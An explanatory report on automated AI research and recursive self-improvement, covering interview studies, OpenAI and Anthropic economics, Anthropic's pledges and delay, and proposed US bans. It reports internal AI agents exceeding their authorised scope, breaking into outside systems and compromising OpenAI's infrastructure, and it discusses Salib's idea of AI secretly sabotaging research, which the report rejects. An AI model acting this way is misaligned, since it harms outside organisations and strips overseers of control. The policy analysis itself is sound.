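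Some evidence is firmer than these anecdotes. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not save a significant amount of time. These results for learners may not apply to veteran researchers. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had grown while review comments per line had fallen, though comments would also fall if the code had improved.

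Formal human approval may not help much. Conitzer compares the person giving it to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI tool has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, he asks, who will overrule a superhuman AI that argues that an even more capable one is safe? Companies also have a reason to stop seeking approval. One professor told Field and colleagues that people will become the bottleneck in automated research and that companies will then try to remove them "by all means".

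An unread change does harm only if it has a flaw that nothing else catches. Managers routinely approve work they could not do themselves, and it mostly goes well because somebody on the team understands the work. In automated research, that somebody may be another AI. A second OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", says staff now have no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the output of another. That catches random mistakes but is much less useful against a blind spot that both copies share.

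### A small group pulls far ahead

The first developer to automate its research could use the model internally to improve faster than its rivals, then use its lead to improve faster still. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state with a modest lead in cyber operations might turn it into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to hold on to power illegitimately.

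This can happen only if the lead lasts. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small at today's pace, but if the leader's research went ten times as fast, four months would equal more than three years of today's progress. Rivals that automated their own research would also speed up, however, so the gap would widen that much only if the leader automated well before they did or they lacked the chips to do the same.

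Whoever leads in AI would also have to turn that lead into other kinds of power. Some new capabilities may favour defenders, and a company with a highly capable model still depends on electricity, chips and a government that could seize its data centres. This route has more uncertain steps than the others, but its outcome would be among the hardest to reverse.

### Dangerous use begins before public release

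A developer can put a new model to work on research as soon as it is trained, but many rules apply only once the public gets access to it. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that such rules miss the risks of automated research altogether. According to Chan and colleagues, current mandatory reporting schemes either don't adequately cover research use inside companies or don't specify which indicators a company must report.

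On several occasions in 2026, AI agents that developers were using or testing internally acted outside their authorised scope, and in some cases they broke into other organisations' systems. A model can therefore affect outsiders before its developer releases it.

Longer safety testing before release can even prolong the risk from a model's use inside the company. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. The delay protected the public from a poorly tested product. With a model capable of automated research, the same delay would let the company use the model for six months without anyone outside seeing how, unless it also restricted its staff's use of the model.

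Legislators could close this gap by writing rules that apply from the first internal use, so it is perhaps the easiest link to break. It may also shrink by itself if companies need revenue too badly to hold models back. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release and six expected something in between. (The paper's abstract says that 17 of all 25 expected such systems to be "increasingly reserved" for internal use by companies or governments, which is a looser claim.)

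### How 25 researchers rank the risk

The study by Field and colleagues is the most detailed record of how researchers rate these dangers. The team interviewed the seven scientists then at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students), three people from other technology firms and two from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

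Of the 25 interviewees, 20 rated the risk from automated AI research as severe and urgent. Eighteen described it as a risk that amplifies others, which the paper calls a "meta risk", and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in six interviews, as did the loss of jobs and human relevance. Three interviewees mentioned commercial pressure to move ahead before it is safe.

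These figures are less reliable than they look. Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 people in one of the paper's charts who rated the risk as serious or primary. The difference may arise because Field identified the themes himself, while the team had Claude sort the answers into categories for the charts. The team did not measure whether a second human reader would have agreed. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, though it appears in only six transcripts. It is safe to conclude that most participants were worried, but the exact number is uncertain.

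The interviewees disagreed about how far AI could improve itself. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. Since 20 interviewees named the risk as severe, at least 11 of those 16 sceptics must have been among them.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) gives three explanations from the interviews: believers join the companies, staff there have seen predictions of failure turn out wrong, and companies gain from exaggeration. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

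The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. According to Field, some of the milestones the researchers named have since passed. They disagreed about what to do, and many doubted that fixed red lines would work.

### Would an AI build a successor it cannot align?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes the assumption that a capable AI will improve itself whenever it can. He begins with the standard case for fearing advanced AI: a system can be highly capable and have bad goals, almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and nobody knows how to give it the right goals reliably. He then argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor faces the same danger, because the successor might compete with it or destroy it.

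Salib argues that an AI might not preserve its goals by copying its training objective into a successor, because it may have learned to pursue something other than that objective. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, although half of them were useless. It had come to value keys as well as chests. Such goals are spread across billions of numbers that neither people nor AI can yet interpret, so a model has no simple way to copy them into a successor.

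The outcome then depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: seeing the risk, improving AI and aligning the improved version. Salib expects them to come in that order, because each seems harder than the last. Most people can follow a film about dangerous AI, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that could build a better one would therefore already see the risk and have a reason not to, and progress would level off at roughly human ability until someone solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would benefit too, because they can already improve AI and so would probably solve alignment soon.

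There is something right about this. People who think alignment is very hard can't just assume that it will be easy for an AI. The argument also weakens the deliberate version of the inherited-flaw story, because a model that cannot read its own goals will struggle to plant them in a successor. (The accidental version requires no such skill.)

However, Salib's argument gives only limited reason to expect safety, because it leaves out most of what is happening now. Salib concedes that people might push AI past human level themselves, that they might run millions of human-level copies together, and that his argument does not cover tool-like systems with no awareness of their own goals. At today's companies, people decide to build the next model and assign the work to agents. An agent's preference about having a successor hardly matters if it does the task anyway. Refusing might not prevent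 its replacement either, since the developer could build the successor by other means, and a model with goals to protect might prefer to take part and influence the result.

Salib also suggests that AI systems might corrupt research data or add bugs to code to stop people from building dangerous successors, which he sees as a way AI could save humanity from itself. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developer's research has already escaped control, and fewer and fewer people read the code it would be sabotaging.

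### Do bottlenecks leave time to react?

A more common objection is that automated research would still face delays. Research needs experiments, training runs take months, and even a brilliant design has to wait for factories and regulators. If so, people will have time to notice trouble and respond.

The evidence on research bottlenecks is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) that put the returns ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On the large assumptions that the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Nobody knows yet whether experiments need more compute in proportion as frontier training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. The supply of internet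 text is also growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, although models that learn from automatically checked attempts depend on it less. Full training runs are slow, but developers can keep improving a model after the main run has finished.

The case for expecting delay is stronger outside the laboratory. Anthropic, quoted by Conitzer, writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, and that bottlenecks like these will set the pace of change for most people. Chan and colleagues add that AI might become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more warning.

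But society also uses elections and drug trials to respond to dangers. A bottleneck gives people extra time only if it slows the threat more than the response. The need to build factories would slow an AI trying to assemble an army of robots, giving governments time to act. It would do little to slow a cyberattack, and a law to prevent the next one would still take years. Bottlenecks are therefore a good reason to doubt that everything will change within months, but people may still have too little time where they need it most.

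### Are the warnings promotion?

Some critics of the industry, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, regard such warnings as promotion. A company that says its product may soon be too powerful to control is also claiming that it is very powerful. The charge fits this risk better than most. A warning about bioweapons mainly alerts investors to liability, whereas a warning about recursive self-improvement (RSI) implies that the product will soon help build an even better one. Conitzer notes that several AI companies may also sell shares to the public soon.

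This makes his reply, that damage is an odd selling point, only partly convincing. He has a stronger case on cybersecurity, where hacking incidents have since confirmed the warnings. He admits the direct evidence for RSI is weaker.

Field agrees that companies have "every incentive to exaggerate" but no longer thinks it safe to dismiss RSI as hype. He points to an open statement in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies say their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and ask the US government to support international work on tools for pacing that development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so it is not independent of them. The interviews are better evidence on this point because the participants spoke anonymously, had little to gain from advertising, and included academics with no product to sell.

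The charge also fits poorly with Anthropic's August risk report, which METR says understated the speed-up. None of this shows that the warnings are correct, since sincere employees can be wrong. But the companies' motives alone don't explain why so many people inside and outside the industry are worried.

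## What a developer gains by automating its research and loses by forgoing it

The companies that warn about automated AI research are also working towards it, and OpenAI has set target dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information's coverage of the livestream described an automated AI researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

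OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it met the first target on time. The intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would also set its own research questions, Fortune reports, so it would make some of the choices that people at OpenAI still make.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for automating research. It can make advanced AI cheaper, so that more people benefit, and it could help solve alignment and build defences, for example by securing critical infrastructure or stopping dangerous AI agents. The company adds that these reasons "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that the decision should depend on humans keeping control and on informed democratic choices.

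The safety reason is valid, but it supports automating only safety research, and OpenAI does not report how much of its agents' work goes to safety and how much to making models more capable. The list of reasons also omits competition, which is much of the reason a company would find it hard to stop.

### How automated research earns money

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from the research their agents do in-house only later, by selling the models it improves. A developer that finishes a better model a month early can sell it for a month before its rivals have anything comparable.

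That month matters because customers can leave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of the company's revenue came through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, or from companies that built those models into their own products. These customers can often switch to another developer's model without rebuilding their products. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large clients had no long-term contract.

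Better algorithms help a developer compete on price as well as quality, because it can pass on to customers some of what it saves on chips. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its lower-cost models, told investors that the cuts increased usage and said that more could follow. A rival whose algorithms improved more slowly would have to accept a lower profit margin to match those prices.

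It is less clear that automation makes the research itself cheaper. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's agents would cost over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days, and those of the top tenth of users over $1.75 million. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but when chips are scarce, it can't sell the computing time that its researchers' agents use, so the true cost may not be far below the list price. The money mainly buys speed. Using each new model in-house before selling it helps a leading developer stay ahead.

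Anthropic gets a further benefit from Claude Code because it sells the agent as well as using it in-house. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) names Claude Code as a key driver of the company's growth. The same improvements to the agent earn Anthropic more from customers and speed up its own research. Anthropic would save little by giving up the internal use, because it would still have to build the agent for customers.

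A start-up such as Recursive, by contrast, would have to find another business if it gave up RSI.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had to file a prospectus, known in the United States as an S-1, describing the business and its risks. The company filed the first public version on 26 October and an amended one on 2 November.

The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement (RSI). He reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic has told its investors that it must automate its research to stay competitive. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow the pace of AI development on its own, and he thinks the filing plays down the danger.

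CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning from the same document's risk section that flaws passed on through RSI could be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as a finance professor told CBS News, so the length of the section proves little. But few companies warn that they could lose control of their main way of improving their product.

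In the amended version, Anthropic said it might soon reach its threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the company had not found that any current model was over the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away in the past. It also said it does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

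So Anthropic is holding back from full RSI while keeping the AI assistance that its researchers already use. A company loses nothing today by forgoing full RSI, because nobody can do it yet. But if it gave up AI assistance, it would lose most of the speed-up that METR found, which came mainly from people working with agents.

The filing treats regulation as a business risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, quotes a warning that a serious incident at any AI company could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic. Yet later in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full RSI. A company can sensibly hold both positions. It may fear rules written hurriedly after an accident and prefer ones it helped to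 shape. A rule that also binds its rivals affects the company very differently from a promise that binds it alone.

### How much of today's revenue depends on it

Claude models are Anthropic's main source of income, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter alone. Anthropic could still legally earn all of this under a rule that stopped it from using AI in its own research but left it free to sell Claude. However, the rule would threaten the quality of the models it sells next.

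The disclosed figures don't show how much of the present quality came from automation. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of the year and about $5 billion more in the third quarter, Israel National News reports, but these totals don't separate research agents from training or serving customers. METR saw what Anthropic spends on agents, but METR's public report is heavily redacted. OpenAI publishes how much its median and heaviest agent users consume, but not the total. OpenAI's revenue is also uncertain because it has not listed its shares. The Paypers reports $50 billion a year, based on a source who told Reuters what OpenAI had told investors.

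METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of the effect on revenue. They imply that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace, and would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI help. Over the ten months from mid-October 2025 to the middle of the third quarter of 2026, the difference adds up to eight months of progress at the old pace, which the company now covers in four. If customers' spending depended only on how good the models were, third-quarter revenue without AI help would have matched Anthropic's quarterly rate of revenue around April. That rate was between the first quarter's revenue of about $4.7 billion and the second quarter's $11.6 billion, well below the actual third-quarter figure of $17 billion.

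This calculation is too rough to be treated as an estimate. METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025, so four months is probably too long. Spending also rose because customers found more uses for models they already had. But customers compare models on sale at the same time, so a company that fell four months behind its competitors might lose more than four months of growth.

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of how much a developer loses when its position weakens. According to thezvi, the company struggled against OpenAI and others that quarter because users disliked several of its models. Its revenue still rose 47% from the previous quarter. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year grew from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which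 means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Demand was growing so fast that a company could lose ground to its rivals and still expand.

It might not be able to do so for long, because Anthropic has planned its costs around growth. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, about twice the company's revenue over the previous twelve. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and has since raised about $107 billion through a share sale and private placement. It could therefore afford a slow quarter or two, but not easily years of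 slow growth.

### The cost of giving it up alone

If only one company stops using AI for research, how much it loses depends on its lead and on how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose AI doubles the pace, so that a company using it makes two units of progress a month instead of one. A three-month lead at that pace is six units. If the leader stops using AI and its rival doesn't, the gap closes by one unit a month, and the rival catches up in six months.

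In general, with an uplift of u and a lead of L months at the assisted pace, the rival catches up after

L · u / (u − 1) months.

The table applies this to a three-month lead. The last column gives the gap as the time the rival needs to cover it at its assisted pace.

| Research uplift | Rival catches up after | Former leader's position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13 months | about a week ahead |
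| 1.5 | 9 months | 1 month behind |
| 1.7 | 7.3 months | 1.9 months behind |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months behind |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 5 months behind |
| 10 | 3.3 months | 7.8 months behind |

At an uplift of 1.7, roughly what METR's figures imply for Anthropic, a company that forwent AI help would keep a three-month lead for a little over seven months. At 1.3, it would still be just ahead after a year. So the risk to a company of acting alone depends heavily on the uplift, which nobody knows well, and the risk increases as the models get better at research.

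The calculation assumes that the uplift is constant and the same for both companies, that the leader loses all of it at once, and that neither company learns from the other. If the rival's uplift rose steadily from 2 to 3 over six months, it would catch up in about 4.4 months instead of six. If the three-month lead were measured at the unaided pace, the rival would close it in three months. Under a milder limit that let the leader keep half of its extra speed, and so move at 1.5 units a month against the rival's two, the lead would last a year.

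A rival that copies the leader's published methods catches up sooner. Once the rival is ahead, however, the former leader can copy the rival's methods, so it might never fall as far behind as the last column shows. The leader could also run larger experiments on the chips its research agents had been using, or rent those chips out.

A company with no lead has no such grace period. With an uplift of 2, it falls behind by two weeks every month it goes without AI help.

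If both companies instead give up AI help together, the leader is still six units ahead, but the rival now makes only one unit a month and needs six months to reach the leader's current position. The lead has doubled from three months to six. A company in front therefore has a selfish reason to support a limit that binds everyone, even though adopting the same limit alone would ruin its position.

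*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, and that the company rejects the charge. The arithmetic is consistent with such a motive but doesn't prove it, because a company that cared only about safety would make the same request, for fear that its own restraint would hand the lead to somebody less careful.

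### What OpenAI's restrictions cost it

No large developer is known to have given up AI help with its research, so there is no direct test of the calculation. Several have slowed or stopped other parts of their work, and OpenAI has published figures on what followed.

On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs isolated workspaces for training. It soon restored the service under much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Most runs on Astra-class models, the company's most capable, were meant to test the new safety and security measures.

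OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

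These percentages imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the computing in question before the change, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips. If all the computing had been equally valuable before, the week's work would have lost about 9% of its value even if the computing that moved was worth only half as much in its new use.

The amount of research did not visibly drop either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that experiments per person reached a record high in August, the month of the second restriction. Growing compute may have hidden a loss, though, and a count of experiments doesn't show whether they were the most important ones.

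A restriction on one model may therefore set a developer back less than the developer fears or a regulator hopes. OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should consider where computing goes when its use is restricted. Other developers have similar reasons to keep their chips in use. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", so leaving chips idle would save it very little.

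The evidence is narrow because the 85% covers one week and only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. More importantly, OpenAI's researchers kept their coding agents throughout. A company that gave up AI help altogether could not make up for the loss by moving chips to another model, because the rule would cover that model too.

### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development, even alone, if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. It removed that commitment in February 2026. The new version relies on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) describes as goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Nolan writes that the new version also commits Anthropic to transparency and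 to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time magazine by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while others continued, and that a commitment by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

His argument is partly about what Anthropic would lose by stopping and partly about what everyone else would gain. The lead calculation supports the first part: if giving up AI help can lose a three-month lead in six months, stopping all development would lose it in three. The second part is harder to accept in full. If one of a few leading developers stops, it no longer produces methods for the others to copy, and they are under less pressure to hurry. This would probably slow them at least slightly, though how much is unknown.

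Amodei's theory of Anthropic's purpose also fits awkwardly with Kaplan's claim. Amodei holds that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt its safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. He writes that when job candidates told other companies which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. If Anthropic's example influences rivals this much, they might also be influenced by a pause.

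Amodei would probably answer that a company's example loses its force when the company loses its lead. He says that the race works better for the company in front, and admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. A practice such as publishing a risk assessment takes away little of a company's lead, so the company can go on setting that example for years, whereas a pause uses up the lead. The distinction is reasonable, but it could also excuse almost any acceleration, since a company can always claim that it needs to be ahead to do good.

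Tech Trenches points to Anthropic's valuation, which was around $4 billion when the company made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. The newsletter does not claim that the rise in value caused the withdrawal, and the dates also fit Kaplan's explanation. Either way, keeping the promise would have cost Anthropic far more by the time it was withdrawn.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. Amodei still says halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

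Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models.

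The delay is small enough for a developer to accept. If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks, it would have lost six weeks of its lead, or half the lead if that was three months. If it had kept working but without AI help, it would have lost three weeks, assuming that AI doubles the pace of progress (an uplift of 2). Delaying pretraining should set a developer back less than a full stop would, because its researchers can use the time to improve the algorithms and data for the later run.

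Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading that day. The week before, they had fallen below their offer price of $83, after closing at $97.17 on the first day of trading. The price had been swinging widely and Amodei announced several measures at once, so the rise is not reliable evidence of how investors valued the delay. Shareholders who disliked the delay could not have voted it down, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to The Tech Portal.

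Anthropic also chose when to delay and for how long, whereas its old promise could have forced it to stop just as a rival was overtaking it. It will choose again in January, when it will know more about what its competitors have ready. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

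## Proposals to prohibit AI systems from improving AI

Anthropic chose its own delay and can end it at any time. A legal ban would bind every developer in a country, or in several countries if their governments signed a treaty. The proposals differ mainly in what they would forbid. A process ban forbids AI systems from improving AI, whatever the result. An outcome ban forbids a kind of system, usually superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in most fields), however developers build it. An input ban forbids something developers need to build such a system, such as very large training runs or research into better algorithms. None of these proposals had become law by December 2026.

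### Bans on the process

An early statement of the idea came in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of the red lines they agreed on rules out AI that replicates or upgrades itself, unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covered creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. It has no end date, penalties or legal force.

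Its exemption for human approval and assistance is broad. People at today's companies approve the large training runs and do some of the work, so the exemption would probably allow even heavy use of research agents. It might do so even if the people approving the plans no longer understood them. Requiring "assistance" is stricter than requiring "approval" because someone has to contribute to the work, but the scientists did not specify how much.

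*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and his co-authors published in October 2024, is a non-binding policy paper that sets out a plan for governments. The plan's first phase is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning AI systems that improve AI systems. The plan would also ban superintelligence itself and set up a licensing system based partly on compute.

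In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic US congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, announced a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would outlaw recursively self-improving models, along with any model that alters its own basic goals or the controls for containing it and shutting it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment and anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. The agency would also license the training and release of frontier models.

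Stan had not seen the bill and relied on CNBC's report of a summary. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also described the bill as still to come, and nobody seems to have reported its introduction since. Khanna does not appear to have published a text either, so the only definitions available are those he has given in interviews.

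Congressman Ro Khanna's descriptions of self-improving AI don't agree with one another. On NBC's *Meet the Press*, he described it as AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and said that it does not exist yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Two weeks earlier, he had called for a ban on AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). A ban using the NBC definition would barely affect current practice. Anthropic's staff still direct its research, so the company could keep nearly all of the speed-up that METR measured. But if a model counts as self-improving whenever its work makes the next model better, the ban would cover the agent that repaired Anthropic's training jobs.

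Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also wants a process ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that he posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its findings on Anthropic. Casar then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to a much broader bill he had already introduced.

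### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and his co-sponsor, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced that bill on 3 September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* dates its formal introduction to 23 September in the Senate (S. 5493) and 24 September in the House (H.R. 10538). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with traits that might lead to it, and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

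The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Sanders and Casar's earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model about as good as people at most office work could have been illegal under the summary's wording, while the press release's wording would require the model to be better than people.

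The bill's most important provision for automated research bans any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three others: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason reports that the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, and that deployment includes use inside a company.

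Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. However, the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. The restriction comes instead from the bill's wording on precursors, which covers much more than a system that builds its successor by itself.

The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, which generally means those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, nobody could train or modify an advanced system, fine-tune one (train it further once finished), or deploy one that was not yet public. Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing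 it.

Certain company decision-makers, and people acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly break certain provisions of the bill, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry, The Standard reports. A company could forfeit its intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business.

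Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. The main exemption from the pause is for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and models already on sale could also stay on sale. But the precursor ban covers possession, and Reason mentions no minimum size for it. If a model on sale today can automate AI research, its developer would break the law by keeping it.

Both versions were still in committee in November. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control. Any bill that hasn't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs and could change the wording.

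### Bans on inputs

The trigger of 10^25 operations is an input ban inside a broader bill. If 10,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach 10^25 in about 29 days, and the leading developers have far more chips than that. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models whose developers have extra duties. A numerical limit has an advantage over a definition of superintelligence, because a developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed it before the run starts.

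The disadvantage of a compute limit is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's ability. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years with 10^25. If AI doubled the pace of that research, the same drop would take one year. The department could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would need to know how fast algorithms were improving. METR learned this at Anthropic but could not publish it.

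A limit on training also doesn't cover the computing that research agents use, because running a finished model is inference, not training. During the pause, a company could in principle have models already on sale search for better algorithms in small experiments. It could then use the results in a large training run once the pause ended, and only the precursor ban would prevent this.

Sanders had earlier proposed a ban on building data centres. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate in March, would halt new construction until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI. This would slow the growth of compute for everyone, including hospitals and banks, but developers could keep automating their research in existing data centres. Voters have also supported restrictions on data centres, though mainly because of electricity bills,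 noise and strain on infrastructure. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, by Landes, reports that about 33 restrictive local measures passed in November's elections.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has gone further than any of the American bills. Its technical governance team has drafted an international treaty that limits training, and *Article VIII* of the draft restricts research as well. Five kinds of work count as Restricted Research:

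- improvements to the methods for making frontier models, if they would raise capability or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use;
- training methods for scattered computers or ordinary consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
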